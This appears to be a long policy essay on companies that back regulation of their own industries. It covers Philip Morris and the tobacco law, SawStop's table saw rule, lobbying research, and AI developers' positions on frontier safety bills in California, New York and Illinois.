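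In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone used the company's internal documents to explain this change. They found that executives wanted to repair a public image that was hurting the share price, the company's political influence and its employees' morale. Regulation would let Philip Morris present itself as a responsible maker of a risky product that informed adults choose to use. It might also help in court, where the company faced enormous claims from smokers and governments.

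None of these benefits has a reliable dollar estimate. UCSF (2005) reported that, in the company's market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. If they were right, the law would reassure some smokers who might otherwise quit. Malone saw the finding as a reason to be cautious about any bill that the world's largest tobacco company could accept.

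Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and its competitors Reynolds and Lorillard nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand. Smokers are loyal to their brands, so a smaller company needs advertising or new products to win them over, and the law restricted both. This would raise rivals' costs, or at least make it harder for them to grow. But some parts of the law did not favor Philip Morris. Tobacco companies pay for the FDA's work roughly in proportion to their sales, so Philip Morris pays the most. The exemption for menthol was especially valuable to Lorillard, whose Newport was the leading menthol brand.

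In exchange, Philip Morris wanted a guarantee that adults could go on buying cigarettes, and it got this when Congress kept for itself the power to ban them. Supporters of the bill also accepted the menthol exemption to secure broad support.

These concessions divided the health groups. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Cancer Society argued that FDA authority would save lives by restricting advertising, forcing companies to disclose dangers and making their products less harmful. Michael Siegel, a public health physician, thought these groups were helping the enemy. In a 2005 post on his blog, Tobacco Analysis, titled *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory*, he used McDaniel and Malone's findings to argue that Philip Morris would benefit most.

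Philip Morris had hoped for such a split and had planned since the 1990s to weaken health advocates by dividing them, according to PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, which describes an internal exercise called Project Sunrise. This is good evidence of the company's intentions but weak evidence against the bill, because a law can divide health groups and still reduce smoking. The advocates had to decide whether the FDA's new powers were worth the respectability that Philip Morris would gain, and the answer depended on how far the agency would use those powers.

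The FDA has used its powers over tobacco less than supporters hoped. Fruit and candy flavors and "light" labels disappeared from cigarettes within about a year of the law's passage. But lawsuits held up the large picture warnings that the law required, and a federal appeals court threw out the first set in 2012. The agency did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Earlier that month, just before President Biden left office, the agency proposed limiting nicotine to a level that would make cigarettes much less addictive.

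Smoking among American adults fell from 20.6% in 2009 to 11.6% in 2022. The law can account for only part of the drop, because smoking was already declining and the federal tax on a pack rose from 39 cents to $1.01 two months before Obama signed the law. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, did not gain a monopoly. Its market share has slipped to a little below half, although it might have fallen further without the law.

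The documents make it unlikely that Philip Morris acted mainly for public health, but they do suggest that it really wanted the law. The Supreme Court's 2000 ruling left the FDA with no authority over ordinary cigarettes, and for most of the next nine years Congress was unlikely to pass anything harsher than the bill on offer. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation could have waited. Philip Morris seems to have thought that some regulation would come eventually, and that a predictable law would suit it better than decades of lawsuits and public contempt.

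Philip Morris stayed out of the lawsuit that Reynolds and Lorillard filed against parts of the law in 2009, but in 2015 it joined them in suing the FDA over how the agency handled changes in product labels.

### SawStop and the table saw rule

In November 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a safety standard for table saws, which have a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. A saw would have to cut no more than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe representing a finger when the probe moved toward the blade at one meter per second. Doctors can usually treat a cut of that depth easily, but a deeper one may damage nerves or arteries.

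SawStop's saws carry a small electrical signal on the blade. When a hand touches the blade, the signal changes and the saw jams an aluminum block into the teeth, stopping the blade in less than five milliseconds. Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented the device in 1999. He tested it on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a band-aid (Adler, 2017, *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*).

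SawStop supported a rule from the beginning. Gass first tried to license the device to established manufacturers. Ryobi nearly agreed in 2002 to pay 3% of the wholesale price of each saw that used it, rising to 8% if the whole industry adopted it, according to Hackaday (2017). No company signed. In April 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection, and in 2004 they began selling their own saws. The airbag suppliers of 1981 had kept quiet partly to avoid offending the car makers who were their customers, but SawStop had no such customers.

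The Power Tool Institute, whose members made about 80% of American table saws, led the opposition. It argued that the industry's voluntary standard, which had required better blade guards since 2010, was enough. Manufacturers also worried about lawsuits. At a 2001 conference of defense lawyers, a lawyer for Black & Decker presented a hypothetical lawsuit involving SawStop. Gass took this to mean that once the industry adopted his device, any saw without it would look defective. The worry was reasonable, since in 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man whose hand had been badly cut by a Ryobi saw that lacked such a device. Underwriters Laboratories, which writes the voluntary standard, proposed requiring the technology in 2015 and again in 2016, but both proposals failed.

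The CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused 49,176 medically treated injuries in 2017, about 9% of them amputations. It put the total cost at $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 per injury. Pain and suffering, which the agency estimated from jury awards, made up 69% of the total.

The table combines the estimates in CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) with further arithmetic. CPSC staff assumed that the device would prevent 90% of the harm, but their published net benefits use 100%, so the fourth row recalculates them at 90%. The fifth row leaves out pain and suffering, which is assumed to be 69% of the cost for every type of saw. The last row applies SawStop's 8% royalty to an invented average wholesale price of $400.

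| Each year, in 2021 dollars | If the device is cheap to add | If it is expensive to add |
|---|---|---|
| Saws sold under the rule | 540,000 | 321,000 |
| Cost of the rule | $208 million | $401 million |
| Net benefit as published | $2.32 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Net benefit at 90% effectiveness | $2.07 billion | $1.11 billion |
| The same, without pain and suffering | $500 million | $70 million |
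| SawStop's royalties | $17 million | $10 million |

On these figures, SawStop's royalties would equal less than 1% of the rule's net benefit. The company could also have earned money by selling more of its own saws and replacement brakes, or by charging a royalty above 8% once the law left manufacturers with no alternative.

Buyers of cheap saws would have faced the largest percentage increase in price. The least expensive models cost about $130, and the CPSC expected their price to rise to $400 or more. It expected total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. Some people would instead use an old table saw or a handheld circular saw, and injuries from those could offset part of the benefit.

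The manufacturers' best evidence was the CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017, which found the risk about seven times higher on saws without the new blade guards. If that was right, new saws were already much safer, and the rule would prevent far fewer injuries. The CPSC admitted that the rule's benefits might then not cover its costs. But hospital emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, although saws with the new guards had become much more common. This trend is more convincing than the study, which covered a single year and may have found less risk on new saws because careful people bought them. The trend isn't conclusive, because the CPSC did not check whether people were using their saws more.

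SawStop's demands harmed the rule more than the guards did. At a March 2011 meeting recorded in CPSC's *Log of Meeting* (2011), Gass defended the 8% royalty as a fair return on his investment and said he hoped the CPSC would require the technology on all saws. Commissioner Robert Adler, who later voted for the rule, replied that he opposed giving any company "a personal windfall via government regulation". The CPSC therefore proposed a limit on the depth of the cut and let manufacturers choose the device.

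Bosch met that limit another way. Its REAXX saw pulled the blade below the table without destroying it, and in CPSC tests it cut no more than 2.5 millimeters into the probe. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which in January 2017 barred Bosch from importing and selling the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. SawStop won this order against its main competitor while it was asking the CPSC to require this kind of protection.

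The German company TTS bought SawStop in 2017 and was no more generous with licensing. In a letter, Republican commissioner Feldman (2023) complained that the head of TTS's North American business had said in 2019 that it would not work out a licensing plan until the effort no longer looked futile. Several tool companies told the CPSC that SawStop had refused to license its technology (Stuart, 2024).

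In February 2024 SawStop promised to give one patent to the public on the day the rule took effect. Its chief executive said opponents had called this patent their key obstacle (SawStop, 2024). But the company owned more than 100 others, and in May it sued the Austrian manufacturer Felder for infringing three of them. Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak (2024) called SawStop "very much a gatekeeper".

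Feldman became the CPSC's acting chairman in 2025. That August the agency announced that it would drop the rule, and it formally withdrew it on September 29. The United States still has no such rule in 2026, and the CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to revive it (Federal Register, 2025). That looks unlikely soon. The agency now lists preventing "a would-be table saw monopoly" among its achievements (CPSC), and Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts at the agency. The National Consumers League, which had campaigned for the rule, blamed manufacturers for resisting a device that had been available for years.

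The monopoly argument prevailed just as it was weakening. Some of SawStop's patents had expired, and Felder and Altendorf were selling saws with their own safety systems, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Most hobbyists couldn't afford them, though, since a Felder saw with the system cost more than $25,000.

SawStop wanted the rule, but people disagree about whether Gass was an inventor who wanted to save fingers and expected a normal reward, or a patent owner who wanted the government to bring him customers. He tried to license the device before he asked for a rule, which supports the first view. SawStop's treatment of Bosch supports the second, because a company that cared most about injuries would have welcomed another saw that prevented them.

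### Why the table saw rule failed

DuPont could promise governments a replacement for CFCs, which helped the treaty. The EPA had a much stronger case for a phaseout once the industry admitted it could develop substitutes within about five years. SawStop had an even better remedy, since its device was already on sale. Philip Morris had no safer cigarette to offer, but the law did not depend on one. The ability to supply a remedy therefore does not explain why only the table saw rule failed.

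SawStop's competitors were in a worse position than DuPont's. The large European chemical companies could develop their own substitutes and expected to profit from them, so they reluctantly accepted limits. A saw manufacturer had to pay SawStop or invent a device that avoided more than 100 patents. Either choice would mean admitting that its older saws could have been safer. But competitors can oppose a rule even when they need nothing from the company that supports it. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the tobacco law even though they could obey it without buying anything from Philip Morris.

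DuPont and Philip Morris differed most clearly from SawStop in joining efforts that already had strong support in government. The EPA had wanted to restrict CFCs since 1980, and the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996. The Senate passed the tobacco bill by 79 votes to 17. SawStop waited eight years for the CPSC to begin work on a rule, and the commissioners approved the 2017 proposal by only 3 to 2.

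The table saw rule might have failed even if SawStop had given its patents away. Joe Mohorovic, one of the two commissioners who voted no in 2017, argued that anyone who wanted a safer saw could already buy one, and free patents would not have weakened that objection. In the notice that ended the rule, the CPSC also withdrew proposals on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, which were not disputes about one company's patents. SawStop's conduct gave the rule's opponents their best argument, but the commission of 2025 would probably have dropped the rule anyway.

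## How much does a divided industry change what becomes law?

The ozone treaty and the tobacco law passed with a leading company's support, and the table saw rule failed despite it. Three cases can't show how often such support matters, especially since historians rarely write about lobbying campaigns that changed nothing. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by studying many issues or companies at once.

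### Money, allies and the status quo

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington between 1999 and 2002 for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the broadest of these studies. To avoid choosing only famous disputes, they picked lobbying organizations at random from disclosure reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each about the last issue they had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, which they followed for about four years. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one side, including people who never worked together.

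Policy did not change on 58 of the 98 issues, changed modestly on 13, and changed significantly on 27. A company that backs a new rule therefore starts with the odds against it, whatever its competitors do.

Money barely predicted who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47%. One reason is that heavy spending by one side tended to prompt heavy spending by the other. Another is that rich and poor groups often shared a side, so they won or lost together. Phone companies, for example, paid for all of a campaign against a 3% tax and recruited consumer groups to associate it with ordinary people, but the tax remained in place.

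Even a very large advantage in resources did not guarantee success. Policy changed on 5 of the 12 issues (42%) where the side seeking change had far more resources than its opponents, about the same rate as for all issues (41%). Policy changed on only 1 of the 7 issues where the defenders of existing policy had far more resources.

Support inside the government mattered more. By the study's estimate, a side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting it within two years if the president's administration was not defending existing policy, and 6% if it was. The administration's position also seems to explain why DuPont and Philip Morris succeeded and SawStop did not.

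Companies opposed other companies on most of the issues. On 16 issues, business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. It won 9 of these, so it lost almost half the time even with no companies against it. Business did much better against labor unions, winning 9 of 11 disputes.

One of the 98 issues closely resembles the airbag dispute. Car makers joined environmentalists in asking for less sulfur in gasoline, while oil refiners, who would have to remove it, objected. The EPA adopted the rule, and the next administration extended it to diesel. But a new report had shown that cleaner gasoline would cut emissions much more than alternatives such as redesigned engines, and Baumgartner and colleagues attribute much of the outcome to the strength of that evidence.

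None of the study's statistical models measures whether an industry was divided, so the study can't show how much division helps. It also probably undercounts lawsuits and narrow regulatory disputes, because the lobbyists interviewed mostly dealt with Congress. State Farm's case might never have entered the sample. Money may matter more than the results suggest, since existing policy reflects earlier lobbying.

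### When all of business agrees

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examined the opposite situation, in which companies of all kinds want the same thing. It studied how often the US Chamber of Commerce, which has members in many industries, got what it wanted from lawmakers since the Second World War. The Chamber can take a strong position only when most of its members agree, as they tend to on tax rates, air pollution and product liability.

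These issues also get the most news coverage. Voters learn enough about them to hold their representatives to account, and unions, consumer groups and environmentalists organize against business. Smith found that business loses such fights unless the public supports it.

It is hard to tell how much unity helps an industry win, because united and divided industries may face different opposition. If companies unite mainly on issues the public watches closely, they also tend to face their strongest opponents when they are united. A simple comparison could then make unity look useless even if it helped. Companies may split more often on obscure issues, where a dissenting firm could be one of the few organized voices legislators hear in favor of a rule. To find the effect of division, researchers would have to compare divided and united industries on issues that got similar attention.

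The 98 Washington issues give Smith some support. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues with high or very high attention (56%) and on 21 of the other 64 (33%). But Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship across their four levels of attention, and they warned that reporters may cover an issue because policy on it is likely to change.

The main weakness of Smith's study for this purpose is that it examines issues that unite all companies, so it misses cases where car makers agree among themselves but insurers oppose them. Business also influences public backing. According to Smith, corporations gain the most influence when they work with think tanks and similar organizations to shape what people believe government should do.

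### Which companies break ranks?

In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard asked why some companies lobbied for the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009. The bill would have set a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, a system called cap and trade. She suspected that companies supported the bill when it would hurt their competitors more than it hurt them.

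Her model starts with two companies that sell the same product and each decide how much to make. A rule adds a cost to every unit, but not the same cost for both:

profit = (α + rival's added cost − 2 × own added cost)² ÷ 9

Here α measures the strength of demand. A company's own added cost counts twice as much as its rival's, so the company gains only if the rule costs it less than half as much per unit as it costs the rival. Adding one foreign competitor that the rule doesn't cover lowers that limit from a half to a third.

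Legislators often give free permits or subsidies to the companies that a rule would hurt most. This softens those companies' opposition, but it also shrinks the advantage that the rule would give the companies supporting it. Kennard uses the model to show that the result is sometimes a weaker rule.

She tested the theory on 8,216 publicly traded American companies, though gaps in the data reduced her two main tests to 2,722 and 531 observations. A company counted as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated its competitors' costs from how many of them were in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. Companies whose competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above average were about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill. How much a company's own area depended on coal made no clear difference.

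In the aluminum industry, for example, Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power and campaigned for the bill. Its competitor Noranda got its electricity from a coal-burning utility and threatened to move to Mexico.

Kennard calls her estimates "purely correlational", and they address only why companies supported the bill, not whether their support helped it. Macedoni and Weinberger's 2026 finding that larger firms are more likely to back strict rules also doesn't show whether that backing has any effect.

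The history of the Waxman–Markey bill suggests its business supporters had real but limited influence. Alcoa, BP and other companies had joined environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which published a detailed plan for cap and trade in January 2009. The House modeled its bill directly on USCAP's proposals and, according to *Naming the Problem*, passed it by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have failed if four supporters had switched sides, so even slight influence could have been decisive. But it died in the Senate. Companies had spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

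### Did these companies really want reform?

Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, criticized researchers for assuming that companies preferred cap and trade to no new rules. He treated much of the companies' support as strategic. They had reason to fear something worse than the bill, because the EPA could regulate emissions under existing law, and it did so after the bill failed. Kennard's results don't rule this out, because a company that expected some climate rule would prefer the one that hurt its competitors most.

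Broockman had reached a similar conclusion about Medicare. In January 1964, ten months before the Democratic landslide, Karl Schlotterbeck of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that more than 90% of elderly people already had adequate medical care. In May 1965 he agreed that some of them had trouble paying for hospital treatment, and he recommended cash benefits. By then Medicare was more likely to pass, though elderly people's medical bills can't have changed much in sixteen months.

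Even insincere support can change a law. After the election, John Byrnes, a Republican congressman friendly to business, proposed voluntary insurance for the elderly that would also cover doctors' bills. He offered it as an alternative to the administration's hospital insurance and did not expect it to pass. The American Medical Association spent more than $900,000 on advertising that called the administration's plan inadequate. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee in charge of the bill, then unexpectedly combined the hospital plan with the proposals from Byrnes and the association. The two opponents could hardly attack ideas they had just promoted, and Congress created a much larger program than they had feared.

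Broockman studied only one program, and *Misrepresented Interests* (Swenson 2018) disputes his account of it. Swenson argues that companies were deeply divided over government health care, that many sincerely supported it, and that their support was sometimes critical to its passage. He objects that business had no reason to pretend, because Congress was not considering anything worse than Medicare. This misses Broockman's point that business groups backed smaller plans to stop Medicare itself.

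Swenson is more convincing when he argues that the national business groups did not speak for all their members. Chapin (2019) agrees that trade associations often opposed health care reform without strong support from the companies they represented. If so, Broockman may have shown what lobbyists wanted rather than what most companies wanted. The same doubt applies to Smith's use of the Chamber. Swenson also cites a July 1964 memo from the auto workers' union about what the three big car makers could save under Medicare. The memo suggests that these companies had a reason to want the program before the election made it likely, but because a union wrote it, it doesn't show that the companies actually wanted it.

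### Does division cause success or follow from it?

Even if dissenting companies sincerely support a bill, that does not show they helped it pass. They may have backed it because it was about to pass anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Congress considers 100 bills. Fifty are popular and each has an 80% chance of passing. The other 50 are unpopular and each has a 20% chance. Some companies break with their industry to back 40 of the popular bills and 10 of the unpopular ones, but this doesn't affect whether any bill passes.

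| | Popular bills | Unpopular bills | Bills that pass | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry divided | 40 | 10 | 34 | 68% |
| Industry united | 10 | 40 | 16 | 32% |

Bills that divide the industry pass more than twice as often, although division did nothing to help them.

Kennard's model predicts this kind of pattern. As a policymaker's own desire for regulation falls toward zero, supportive companies stop spending on lobbying, while opponents keep spending to prevent regulation. She points to George W. Bush's administration, when an oil industry group lobbied against the Kyoto climate treaty and she found no sign of significant pressure from the other side. USCAP does not fit the model neatly, since it formed in 2007, while Bush was still president. Its members may have been preparing for his successor.

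The order of events can sometimes show whether a company's support could have helped pass a law. Colorado's largest electric utility, Xcel Energy, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard put a heavier burden on competitors with older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter one. Xcel's change of position came too late to have caused the first standard, but it may have helped pass the second. A company might also endorse a bill because it looks likely to pass, and so improve the bill's chances further.

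Business support for a rule can also disappear later. Genovese and Tvinnereim, in *Who opposes climate regulation?* (2018), argue that companies may come to support a gradual policy in its early years and then oppose it as it becomes stricter. The European Union, for example, gave its industries free emission permits to protect them from foreign competitors, and planned to replace the permits with a carbon charge on imports. *Climate hypocrisy* (2025), an analysis of large companies' public statements by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, reports that industries are now pressing to keep the free permits alongside the charge. Counting a rule's business supporters on the day it passes may therefore overstate how divided the industry is.

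The most useful evidence would be a comparison between the date a company broke with its industry and an independent record of the bill's chances at the time, such as private vote counts. DuPont changed its position on CFCs in 1986, when its staff already expected regulation, so its support is weak evidence that the industry divided before regulation became likely. State Farm sued after the repeal, so it can't have supported the rule because the rule seemed likely to succeed. But dates alone are not enough, because companies can anticipate political changes. Researchers would also need to know whether particular legislators or officials changed their minds after the company did, and whether they had other reasons to.

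A better test would use differences between companies that are unrelated to a bill's popularity. Kennard's data on coal reserves are promising because politics didn't determine where the coal is. With data on many bills, researchers could check whether bills that affected competitors very unequally passed more often than equally popular bills that affected them more evenly. Coal would still be an imperfect test because it also influences legislators directly. An aide recalled that when Senator Joe Lieberman asked Evan Bayh of Indiana to support climate legislation, Bayh kept showing him a map of how much each state relied on coal.

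## Which AI developers have backed which frontier bills?

AI developers usually announce their positions on frontier bills in letters or posts, whose dates can be compared with each bill's progress. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have joined most of these debates. The table lists the main state bills.

| Bill | Support | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Anthropic, with reservations; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, US Chamber of Commerce | Veto, September 2024 |
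| California SB 53 | Anthropic; OpenAI later | Chamber of Progress and other trade associations | Law, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | OpenAI says it worked with legislators | Industry lobbyists, who won changes | Law, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI | Anthropic | SB 315 became law instead |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic, OpenAI | NetChoice, Computer & Communications Industry Association, Chamber of Progress | Law, July 2026 |
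| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI | Business Software Alliance | Law, September 2026 |

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, the first frontier bill to reach a governor. It covered models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training such a model and be able to shut it down completely. They would also have had to assess the model's dangers before release, withhold it if the risk was unreasonable, and hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have written guidance and auditing standards.

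If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense. For the least expensive models the bill covered, which cost $100 million to train, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter because they let the state seek large penalties for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic had written its own safety policy less than a year before and had found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product.

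Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own plans. The state would step in only if a company had no plan, failed to carry it out, lied about it or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability for the damage. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and to remove contractors from the whistleblower protections. It would commit to supporting the bill only if legislators accepted every change.

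California legislators accepted many of Anthropic's suggested changes to the state's AI safety bill. The committee passed the amended bill on August 15, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the attorney general's power to sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. In Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, Wiener said he had "accepted a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had met the core concerns of Anthropic and others.

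On August 21 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested. Anthropic (2024) thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Legislators had kept the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections, and Amodei worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous. He did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign the bill, so calling the letter an endorsement is an exaggeration. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, supported the bill more plainly.

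OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose his bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal experts should deal with risks such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It supported three bills in Congress, which it described as backing a federal safety institute, research and education, not as placing duties on companies. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves.

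Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that SB 1047 would make California unfavorable to AI development, ThePrint reported. According to LAist, opponents argued that compliance costs would hurt startups and that fear of liability would deter companies from releasing open-source tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, cited a poll in which 82% of California voters supported the bill's core provisions.

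The bill "squeaked by" in the Assembly on August 28, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day (BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*), and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

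### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier models, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener put some of their recommendations into SB 53, which applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also have to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it sets no standard for the companies' plans and does not forbid the release of any model.

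The bill was stronger when it first went through the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which passed it 10 to 0. Its sponsors then weakened it, making many of the changes in amendments dated September 5, 2025. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The committee attributed the changes to opponents' concerns.

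Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after those amendments. Anthropic (2025) said the bill would legally require practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would keep competition from tempting them to cut back on safety. It also said future laws should require developers to describe their tests in greater detail and let regulators update the rules, a power much like the one legislators had just taken from the attorney general. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits or the larger fine.

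Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though the bill was weaker than the law it had said was needed. SB 53 closely resembled the plan Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. Under both, companies would write their own safety plans, the state would punish dishonesty and broken promises, the reporting deadline was 15 days, and contractors were not covered. But the bill left out liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In August 2024, Amodei had also told Newsom that disclosure alone might let companies publish very weak plans, and that stronger incentives were essential. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own plan, which gives it some reason to promise less.

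Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's official list of supporters, and none was named among the opponents. The opposition came from trade associations. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

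In a joint letter, the California Chamber, TechNet and CCIA said that a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to the exemption for smaller companies, which Anthropic had praised, and cited China's DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model.

OpenAI did not initially support SB 53. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership that would spare American companies what its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025). That August, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom asking California to avoid duplicating the rules of similar democratic governments, and noted that it planned to sign a European code of practice with many of the same requirements. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI ultimately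 endorsed the law.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than California's SB 53. It required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and New York then overhauled it to follow California's model. The two laws now use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

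Negotiators also quietly removed the RAISE Act's requirement for outside audits after months of talks in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The exact timing is unclear. When the California committee compared the act with SB 53 in September 2025, after the New York legislature's vote, it did not list audits among the differences, so the requirement may already have been gone.

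It is also hard to say which companies asked for the changes. OpenAI later said it had worked with legislators in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties, but it could have said that whether it had strengthened the bills or weakened them.

### Illinois: from a liability shield to audits

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for disasters. A developer that had published a safety plan would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused the incident intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). This would have applied even if AI had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

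OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Its representative also warned legislators about inconsistent state rules, according to PPC Land. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because courts do not usually consider a company's state of mind when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

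Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report serious incidents. The bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

State senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315, the bill that became law, and announced it on May 13. It started from California's law and added outside audits. This time, Anthropic and OpenAI both testified in favor. The table compares it with Wiener's two bills.

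| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duty to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |

In 2024 Anthropic objected to the 72-hour deadline and to protecting contractors, and was uneasy about the audits. In 2026 it supported a bill with all three. OpenAI moved further, from backing a liability shield in April to backing mandatory audits in May. OpenAI's endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

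Under SB 315, the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own published plan, not whether the plan is any good or the model is safe. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report and give the state the full report on request, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains.

Most of the opposition was still about the audits. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress called them premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) made the same complaint on behalf of startups. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of small AI companies, told senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The requirement applies only to frontier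 developers with revenue above $500 million, which can afford lawyers, but Kudon also argued that fast-growing companies might soon pass that threshold. NYU's center responded to the complaint about missing auditors by saying that companies had until 2028 to prepare and that the law would itself encourage the development of auditing methods.

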